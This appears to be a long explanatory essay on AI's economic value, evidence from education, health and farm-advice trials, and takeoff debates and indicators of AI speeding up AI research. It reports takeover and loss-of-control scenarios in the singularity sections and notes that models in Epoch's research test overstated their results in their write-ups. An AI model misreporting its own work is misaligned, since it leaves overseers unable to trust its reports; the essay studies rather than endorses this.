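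The latest estimate of Americans' surplus from generative AI, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly. Consumers worldwide were expected to spend about $14 billion on these tools in 2025, so Americans' surplus that year was at least eight times what they paid.

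A minority of users account for much of the total. Half would give up the tools for about $11 a month. But 12% refused even $500, and counting them at $500 each accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may value the tools at far more than $500, while others may have refused without much thought because the question was hypothetical. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so no company could collect $183 billion by charging for chatbots.

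Caoui (2025) used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate that surplus per user rose by 38% to 54%, or $37 to $53 a month, from 2024 to 2025. Those figures imply a starting value of about $98 a month, which is also the average in the Stanford team's 2025 survey, so the two estimates may not be independent.

A service can produce a large consumer surplus without needing donations, as chatbots already do for Americans. Measuring benefits in money also makes poor people's gains look small, because a family living on $3 a day might accept a few dollars instead of a tutor that would teach its child to read.

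### The child learns, but someone else pays

A six-year-old can't buy a tutor or borrow against future wages to pay for one, so parents or a school have to pay.

Suppose it costs $2 million to adapt a reading program to Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. A million children would use it, and each would later earn an extra $20 in today's money. Their parents can afford $1 per child. A company would lose $1 million on the project, even though the children would gain $20 million. A donor or a government could pay the $2 million and give the program away.

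Devex's *Global Learning XPRIZE finalists chase $10M prize for literacy solutions* quotes Matt Keller, who led the competition, on "a billion person market" of poor parents who would buy their children a learning device at a low enough price. Keller thought this market could reach more children than any charity or UN agency.

### The Global Learning XPRIZE

In 2014 XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, offered $15 million for software that would let children teach themselves basic reading, writing and arithmetic within 15 months. Elon Musk funded the prize, according to Fox Business' *The Latest*. The software had to work on a tablet in places with no teacher, and finalists had to let anyone copy and adapt their code.

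XPRIZE (2019) reports that 198 teams from 40 countries entered the Global Learning XPRIZE. Five finalists received $1 million each and prepared Swahili versions of their software for a field test in Tanzania with nearly 3,000 children. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *What is the Global Learning XPRIZE?*, each finalist's software went to 28 villages, and another 30 villages got no tablets until the test was over. The children were aged 7 to 10. Testers assessed them in autumn 2017, the tablets arrived that December, and the final assessment took place in March 2019.

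At the start, 74% of the children had reportedly never attended school, and more than 90% couldn't read a single word of Swahili. XPRIZE announced that 15 months with the tablets had halved the second figure. This is a large change for children without a teacher, but roughly 45% still couldn't read a word. The announcement also doesn't include the change in the 30 villages without tablets. Some children there may have learned to read a few words from relatives or started school, so the halving probably overstates the software's effect.

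The judges found no clear difference between the two best programs. Kitkit School, made by the company Enuma, and onecourse, made by the London nonprofit onebillion, shared the $10 million grand prize. However, XPRIZE's *Global Learning* now credits Kitkit School with the highest gains. Imagine Worldwide (2024), a charity that uses onecourse, reports that onecourse produced larger gains than three of the other finalists. RoboTutor, one of the losing finalists, drew on Carnegie Mellon's long research into reading tutors that listen.

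XPRIZE estimates that the five finalists spent about $200 million on their software, more than 13 times the prize money. If that is right, the prize attracted a lot of other money, though some teams would have built similar products anyway. A prize also spares the donor the cost of failed attempts, which the losing teams bear.

Both winners continued their work. According to XPRIZE, Enuma's learning software has reached more than 14 million young people in 74 countries, and onebillion's has reached 750,000 children in 17 countries. These are counts of users and may include children who opened the software only twice. Better evidence of learning comes from Malawi, where onecourse has spread through government schools rather than sales to parents.

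### Does the software work in Malawi's schools?

Malawi's first years of primary school average more than 80 pupils per qualified teacher. *Two-year RCT of EdTech in Malawi* (Levesque, Bardack and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomized trial with 578 children at two schools without electricity. One group left class for 40 minutes a day to use onecourse for reading, another did the same for mathematics, and a third stayed in class. COVID-19 and a teachers' strike closed the schools several times, so the children had 13 months of use over two years.

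The reading group finished 0.37 standard deviations (SD) ahead of the children who had stayed in class, and the mathematics group 0.54 SD ahead. But only 29% of the reading group reached the government's standard for emerging or fluent readers. Imagine Worldwide ran both the tablet programme and the trial, so it had an interest in a good result. A fifth of the children missed the final test (24% of those without tablets and 18% of those with them).

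The children were enrolled in school and the tablets supplemented their teachers, which was not the use XPRIZE had in mind. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the tablets would teach a child in a village with no school.

The Malawian government began a national tablet programme in 2023, reaching 500 schools and more than 247,000 pupils in the first year, and plans to extend it to all 6,000 primary schools. Imagine Worldwide's *Building Education Foundations through Innovation & Technology (BEFIT)* (2024) reports that average reading scores rose from 23% to 31% in the first year. But every school in the study had tablets, so the rise includes whatever pupils would have learned without them. In an earlier Tanzanian trial of the programme's software, pupils who used it gained 8 points and those who did not gained 5.

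The charity could compare schools that started in September with those that started in January. The September group used the software for 31 hours on average and the January group for 21. The September group improved slightly more, but chance could explain the difference.

A much larger trial, led by researchers at the University of Chicago, should provide more conclusive evidence. AEA RCT Registry's *Last Mile Education Technology* (2026) lists 125 schools with the programme and 221 without it. The first follow-up was due in June 2026, and the trial runs until January 2028. The researchers have not published any results yet.

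The gains may be much smaller than in the two-year trial because pupils will use the tablets far less. Schools in the standard group schedule 150 minutes a week, but the researchers expect only about 27 hours of use a year because pupils miss school and handing out and collecting tablets takes about ten minutes of every half-hour session. About 60% of that use, or 16 hours, is spent on reading. Children in the earlier reading group averaged 101 hours on reading. If learning rises in proportion to hours, their gain of 0.37 SD would shrink to about 0.06 SD a year.

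The new trial has a good chance of detecting an average gain only if the gain is at least 0.12 SD, so its first follow-up could miss a smaller real benefit. But early hours of use may help more than later ones. In a 2015 trial, eight weeks of an earlier version raised mathematics scores by 0.63 SD.

### What does $100 buy?

Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Tennessee programme costs roughly $15 per pupil per year. The table compares the programme with the Nigerian lessons that used Microsoft Copilot and with intensive human tutoring, at an assumed cost of $3,000.

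| Programme | Cost per pupil | Gain | Gain per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with AI tutor, Tennessee | $15 | 0.06–0.08 SD a year | 0.40–0.53 SD |
| Copilot lessons, Nigeria | $48 | 0.24 SD in English | 0.50 SD |
| Human tutoring | $3,000 | 0.3 SD | 0.01 SD |

On these figures, the Tennessee programme produces 40 to 53 times as much learning per dollar as a human tutor. This comparison favours the software because $15 can't cover the staff who ran the daily remedial sessions, the classrooms or the computers. Tennessee's schools already had all of these, so $15 may be close to the true cost of adding the software there. For a school without computers, buying a $300 laptop that lasts four years would raise the annual cost to $90 and reduce the gain per $100 to between 0.07 and 0.09 SD. That is still at least six times the figure for human tutoring, but a school that also had to hire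 staff for the sessions could lose the advantage entirely.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The two-year Tennessee trial couldn't rule out an effect of zero, and Khan Academy might have done as well without the AI.

Even if the figures are right, the ratio describes small gains spread over many pupils. Spending $100 on seven licences for one child would not produce a gain of 0.5 SD, because the child needs only one and school hours are limited. With $15,000, a school could buy software that gives 1,000 pupils about 0.07 SD each or tutoring that gives five pupils 0.3 SD each. The software would produce far more learning in total, but it would move a pupil at the 20th percentile only to the 22nd, while a tutor would move the same pupil to the 29th.

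For $165,000, a school could buy both the software for all 1,000 pupils and human tutoring for the 50 who are furthest behind.

### Medical advice in Kenya

AI Consult is a tool that reads a patient's record during a visit and warns the clinician about possible mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to assist clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor to consult. A study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

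*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of whether the tool helped patients get better. The researchers randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed 9,347 of their patients. Experts who reviewed the notes found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group, compared with 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, treatment failure was estimated to be less likely in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

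One reason may be that the officers often didn't follow good advice. Experts checked 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The AI tutor was also underused, as pupils rarely wrote to it.

The tool could be good value even if its effect is small. The language model cost four cents a patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The trial's central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which would put the model's cost at $8 per failure avoided. But the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, and the four cents doesn't include building the tool or training staff.

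Narrowing that range would be expensive. epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in clinics like these. A chain of 16 clinics has little reason to pay for such a trial, since every other clinic in Africa could use the results. This makes the trial a good candidate for donor funding.

### Advice for farmers

The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that most countries have only one farm adviser for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. Companies have trouble filling the gap, partly because a farmer who buys good advice can pass it on to the whole village.

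The best recent evidence concerns a digital service that doesn't depend on AI. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomized access to it among 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. Farmers with access knew more about recommended methods, used them more and had modestly larger harvests on average. In areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, harvests were up to 9% larger and severe crop losses up to 21% less common. Those are the most favourable figures, so a government shouldn't expect them everywhere. Satellite measurements of plant growth supported the main results, which makes it less likely that farmers were telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

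AI could make such a service more useful by answering each farmer's questions. Farmer.Chat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, takes questions by text, voice or photograph, such as a picture of a diseased leaf. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages, where farmers were due to have access until December 2026. Another trial, in 317 Ethiopian villages, runs until 2028. Neither has reported results.

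The Gates Foundation has also funded AI advice pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The evidence in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) comes from a survey of more than 800 users, which can show whether farmers like the advice but not whether they harvest more.

### Pledges and spending

The largest sums are promises. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI, but set no date for spending it. Its later commitment of $60 million for farm forecasts has a specific target and deadline. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI promised $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and surrounding communities by 2028.

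That last pledge includes technology and technical support as well as money. Such gifts are hard to value, because a company may count free use of its model at full price even if providing it costs much less. The pledge comes to $50,000 a clinic, which would cover 1.25 million consultations at Penda's four cents a patient. Running a model therefore seems to be a small part of the expense, and most of the money will presumably have to go on equipment, training and adapting the tools.

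Anthropic has recorded $2 billion in accounting charges for matching its employees' donations. It is unclear from these charges when charities will receive the money, and the charities may spend none of it on AI services.

A donor has already paid XPRIZE's $15 million, and the software that money helped to produce is in use. Donors have also paid for part of Malawi's programme. The Nation, a Malawian newspaper, names the Global Partnership for Education, a fund for schooling in poor countries, among the programme's supporters. In *Imagine Worldwide* (2025), The Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, announced support for the charity's work in Malawi, Sierra Leone and Tanzania.

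Governments often contribute staff and time, which don't appear in announcements. Malawi put 90 minutes of tablet lessons a week into the official timetable. PxD, the nonprofit that built the farm advice service in Odisha, reports in *Customized digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss* that it handed full ownership to the state government in 2022.

A government that takes over a programme must also pay for it. If one $100 tablet serves ten children and lasts four years, Malawi's 3.8 million pupils in the first four grades will need $9.5 million of new tablets every year. The University of Chicago team plans to keep testing pupils after the government takes over from Imagine Worldwide, including those who start school after the handover.

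## Must useful AI come well before a singularity?

Useful AI came first. Companies have sold access to language models since 2020, and no singularity has followed so far. But nothing guaranteed this order. The time between useful AI and any singularity depends on how much AI speeds up its own improvement and how early it starts to do so. People who expect a singularity have argued about both for more than twenty years.

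### A decade of profit, or none

In a December 2004 essay, Corwin tried to tell investors what AI research might earn. Corwin thought a cautious estimate was nearly impossible. Making one meant assuming that AI would affect the economy before it changed everything else, that progress would pause long enough for companies to sell products, and that developers would keep control of what they had made.

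Corwin defended the second assumption by arguing that every design has a limit. An AI might get stuck at the level of a mouse or a dolphin, or at a level far above people. Getting further might take a completely new theory, though Corwin saw no reason why the second theory should take longer than the first. AI would therefore advance through a series of plateaus, each arriving sooner than the last. The profitable period would come while AI was still limited, though Corwin couldn't estimate how long it would last.

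Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He replied that there could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money" if AI improved only as fast as people built better computers. But if AI could improve itself while still below human level, and then took off at once, "this decade does not exist". Extra computing power could also trigger this takeoff in an AI that had reached that point. In one of his examples, the AI earns a billion dollars and the company's directors buy it a new supercomputer, which ends the period of useful AI before the takeoff.

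He also objected that Corwin's plateaus need not take long. Suppose an AI is stuck until someone makes 1,000 small improvements to it. This would take ten years if people made 100 improvements a year, but only ten days if an AI made 100 a day. Ten days would not leave time to sell anything.

### How feedback shortens the useful period

Suppose AI's ability has to double five times between when it first becomes useful and when it passes human beings. On a steady curve, where people do all the research and each doubling takes two years, the useful period lasts ten years.

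On the other curve, AI helps with the research, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If that fraction is a half, the five doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 years, or about 3.9 years. The table gives the length of the useful period for several strengths of feedback. In the last column, feedback starts three doublings before AI becomes useful.

| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Feedback starts when AI becomes useful | Feedback starts three doublings earlier |
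|---|---|---|
| The same (no feedback) | 10 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 8.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 75% | 6.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 6 months |
| 25% | 2.7 years | 15 days |

If feedback starts only when AI becomes useful, the period can't be shorter than two years, because the first doubling still happens at human speed. The period nearly disappears only if feedback is both strong and early, which means AI would have to be good at AI research before it was good at anything customers wanted to buy.

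Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another limit, the generation time, which is how long each cycle takes when one AI helps to build the next. Changing the software around a model might take seconds, developing a better way to train a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord thinks the fastest cycles would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed, and the slower ones probably can't become instantaneous.

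If each cycle of the loop takes at least three months and yields one doubling, five doublings take at least 15 months. The table's shortest entries, six months and 15 days, would both rise to 15 months. If a cycle yielded several doublings, the period would be shorter, so a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee a long period.

Progress could even be very fast without runaway growth. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast, after which research speeds up no further. A useful period that would have lasted ten years would then last one.

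### Hanson's case from history

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses each of its tools to improve the others. It keeps the best ones to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

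Hanson concluded that a good tool needs a few brilliant ideas and thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If the same is true of AI, a laboratory can't get far in secret, because it needs customers to find the faults. Useful products would then be part of the route to more capable AI.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair comparison, because better software did not improve the programmers' brains. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he answered a similar claim, that chip-making already improves itself because engineers design chips on computers. He asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had only computers from 1998, and how much they would speed up with computers from 2018. He argued that an AI that redesigned itself would be different because it would improve the designer as well as the tools.

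Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that such a loop should either stall or accelerate rapidly. Long, gradual improvement would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Even a slow AI might speed up. He imagined one that needs fifty years to make its planned changes, and then gets 10,000 times as much computing power. If this makes its work only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years.

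A reader commented that the rate in the equation for compound growth can take any value, and that no single value separates slow growth from fast. The table supports this. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, any number of doublings fits within 20 years, so improvement eventually accelerates without limit. But AI would still be useful for 8.2 years before it passed human ability. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that a singularity would come and still be wrong about how much time there would be to sell products first.

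Hanson also appealed to history in *Foom Debate, Again*. He pointed out that dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but that growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of human beings, farming and industry. AI that can change its own design would be one more influence, so he thought it unlikely to cause a fourth jump without a special reason. In a 2011 debate he still allowed a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and was glad that someone was working on it.

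Hanson's record is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it can't rule out a jump, because three events are a small sample and none of the earlier influences could do research.

Hanson also expected fast change. Yudkowsky understood him to expect that the next great innovation might make the world economy double every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. They disagreed mainly about whether one small team would leave everyone else behind or the whole economy would speed up together. In either case, a company that planned to sell AI tutors for ten years might not have that long.

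### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general reason to expect useful AI first. It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. So if many companies are trying to build an extremely powerful AI, one of them should build a slightly weaker one earlier. Christiano argued that the weaker version would already transform the world and cause growth almost as fast as the stronger one would.

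He proposed a test, which the research group AI Impacts used in a search for historical precedents. Progress counts as slow if world output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

| Output doubles in | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% (typical of recent decades) |
| 8 years | 9% |
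| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow" is a misleading name, since 19% a year would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The change could also feel sudden. In an example from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI's output is a substitute for people's and triples every year. The table adds 3% annual growth in human output, which is set at 100 in the year when AI catches up.

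| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 | 90 | – |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, and doubles again in year 5, so this world passes Christiano's test. But in year 0 AI produces little more than 1% of output. Someone who waited for growth to reach 20% before building a product would have about two years until output was doubling annually.

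Output can also be a poor measure of what AI can do, because a large improvement in the technology may barely change it. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves other prices unchanged. A $100 basket would then cost $55, and the same income would buy about 1.8 times as much. If AI improved a further thousandfold and made that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would still cost about $50, and the same income would buy only about twice as much as it did originally.

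Tom Davidson avoided this problem by counting tasks in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Assuming that general AI arrives by 2100, he gave roughly even odds that this would take less than three years, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. He called the estimates unstable. They cover only the last part of the period in which AI is useful but not yet general, because AI can bring in substantial revenue before it can do 20% of these tasks.

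### Yudkowsky's reply in 2021

Yudkowsky went through the essay in September 2021 and then discussed it with its author, Christiano, in a published exchange. Yudkowsky's main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year, with no boom, until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

He granted that every powerful system has a forerunner, but denied that the forerunner's effect must be proportionate. A machine with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it was useless as a source of power. The first AlphaFold wasn't good enough to replace laboratory methods of finding protein shapes, while AlphaFold 2 was starting to be good enough. Chimpanzees have brains very like ours, but they haven't made a tenth of our progress toward reaching the Moon.

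The chimpanzee comparison was the most disputed. Christiano answered that evolution never selected apes for the ability to build an economy, whereas companies deliberately look for useful AI and should find the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for doesn't matter, because the human case shows that a small change in design can produce a mind that handles far more kinds of problems.

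That is evidence that such a jump is possible, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find one before they have sold many weaker systems. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, saying that the training method behind models like GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) leads somewhat more towards broad but shallow ability, which could earn money early.

He also argued that regulation and habit would keep AI from changing the economy much. By 2021 scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was for other steps. If the whole process takes 300 days, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour still leaves a wait of 299 days. Self-driving cars also need permission to use the roads.

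This is a good reason to expect output to lag behind ability, but a weaker reason to expect few useful products, because a programmer can start using a coding agent right away without a regulator's approval. By this stage the two men disagreed mainly about whether AI's commercial uses would grow large enough to double world output before a far more powerful AI appeared, not about whether such uses would exist.

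### What has happened since 2022?

Christiano's claim about weaker versions has held up well. Labs released a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and customers paid for them long before any model could do everything a person can. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year.

A rough calculation shows how much this should count against a sudden jump. Suppose someone who expected a jump thought AI's annual revenue before it would peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with the peak equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Revenue has now passed the first four steps, which this person would have given a one in three chance. Someone who expected revenue to climb through the whole range would have been certain of it. The evidence therefore favours the gradual view by about three to one,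 which is significant but far from conclusive.

Even that may be too generous, because a believer in a sudden jump needn't have expected low revenue. Yudkowsky was warning about AI that could improve itself, and in 2004 he allowed for a profitable decade if AI depended on computers that people made. Language models have depended heavily on such computers, and they have been earning money for only six and a half years.

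His supercomputer example has held up less well. AI companies have earned billions and spent far more on computing power, and their models have improved without people suddenly losing control over the pace of the work. Either the models weren't yet at the point he had in mind, or reaching it has less dramatic effects than he expected. The record so far doesn't show which explanation is right, and AI now does a growing share of AI research.

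Gradual progress so far is also weak evidence about the rest of the path. In the earlier example of five doublings, suppose feedback is negligible for the first three, which take two years each, and then makes each of the last two take half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, so after six years of steady progress, only eighteen months would be left. Ord makes the general mathematical point that measurements over a limited stretch can't establish whether growth will run away later, unless one already knows the shape of the curve.

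Growth in world output doesn't settle the matter either. It remains far below the 19% a year needed to double output in four years, let alone one, but both sides would expect that at this stage. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, and the two laboratories' sales are about a thousandth of that. Sales are an imperfect measure of AI's share because they leave out the value of free use and the earnings of other AI companies. If AI's share were a thousandth and its output tripled every year, as in the example that passes Christiano's test, AI would be about six years from matching human output, and its effect on world growth would still be too small to notice.

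## How can the time left be judged?

No indicator gives a date for a singularity. The most useful ones track how much AI speeds up AI research, because that feedback could shorten the time left. During 2026, AI took on much more of the research at leading laboratories, but it was still poor at deciding what to investigate. Recent forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly everything range from 2030 to 2050.

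### How much AI research does AI do?

The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

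A success rate like this depends on which tasks people give the agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If they get equal numbers of each, their success rate is 50%. If researchers come to trust them and assign three hard tasks for every easy one, the rate drops to 35%, even though the agents are as good as before. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers learn to avoid giving them tasks they are likely to fail.

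In September, OpenAI explained that it uses an AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded and leaves out tasks with an unclear outcome. It also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and experiments need scarce computing power.

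The pace of progress would be a better indicator. The evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure it, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

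The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

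*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the pace really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Suppose half of past progress came from more computing power for training and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments get no extra computing power, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times (3²) as much work. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

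The answer depends heavily on the first number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times as much work.

Epoch AI ran a more direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so a laboratory that relied on its agents' reports would think it was closer to automating AI research than it was.

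This test is hard to repeat because each new model's training data may describe the method. Two newer models were trained on such descriptions and still didn't fully solve the task.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of research ability are too narrow because they cover only work a computer can check. Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid this limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central question of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

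METR's finding is consistent with these failures if agents mostly carry out people's ideas faster. Research would then speed up until the laboratory ran short of good ideas or of computing power to test them. A self-sustaining loop would need agents to supply the ideas too.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For each piece of that text, the developer takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that piece coming next and drops the minus sign. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model that always gave the correct next piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

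In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one process. He therefore published OpenAI's record of loss on its own computer code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of that record, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If a model gave the right continuation a 50% chance, its successor a year later would give it 51% at the old pace and 58% at the new one.

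AI-assisted research might explain the change, but so might a backlog of ordinary human research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that two years of human research then all took effect in a single model around March 2026. Loss fell by about 0.04 in the two slow years and 0.12 in the following nine months. If gw is right and the delay began in February 2024, the improvement should be averaged over the whole period, which gives roughly 0.06 a year, between two and three times the old pace instead of seven.

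Loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, shows that the effect can be very large by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities scale.

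Conversely, loss can improve faster than anything a user would notice. Loss for OpenAI's models has broken from its old trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index have not. On 5 December METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use a longer answer, so that a model with lower loss gains less from extra time to reason. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

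### Task length

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's best-known measure, which expresses an AI agent's ability in hours of human work. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate by human completion time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. This measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it works, as agents usually finish several times faster than people.

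*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models in early 2025 could complete software tasks around 110 minutes long, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's old tasks became unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest length as about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

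Going from week-long tasks (40 hours) to year-long ones (2,000 hours) requires 5.6 doublings. If the trend continues, that would take 20 months at the recent pace or more than three years at the old one. Even then, a model that succeeded at year-long programming tasks half the time might still be unable to run a school.

The estimated doubling time seems sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The task lengths could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

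But a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Real work is also messier than a test. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of the company, which is rarely true of an actual job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on tests with records of how agents perform inside two companies. According to Naam's figures, as reported by Faisal, agents complete 80% of tasks that are 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The estimates from tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

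The 80% threshold makes the gap look alarming, since the same OpenAI agents complete almost half of tasks that take two to four hours. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if agents improved as fast at real work as they do on the tests, their performance at real work would lag by about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

Agents do worst where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. However, Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

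### The Epoch Capabilities Index

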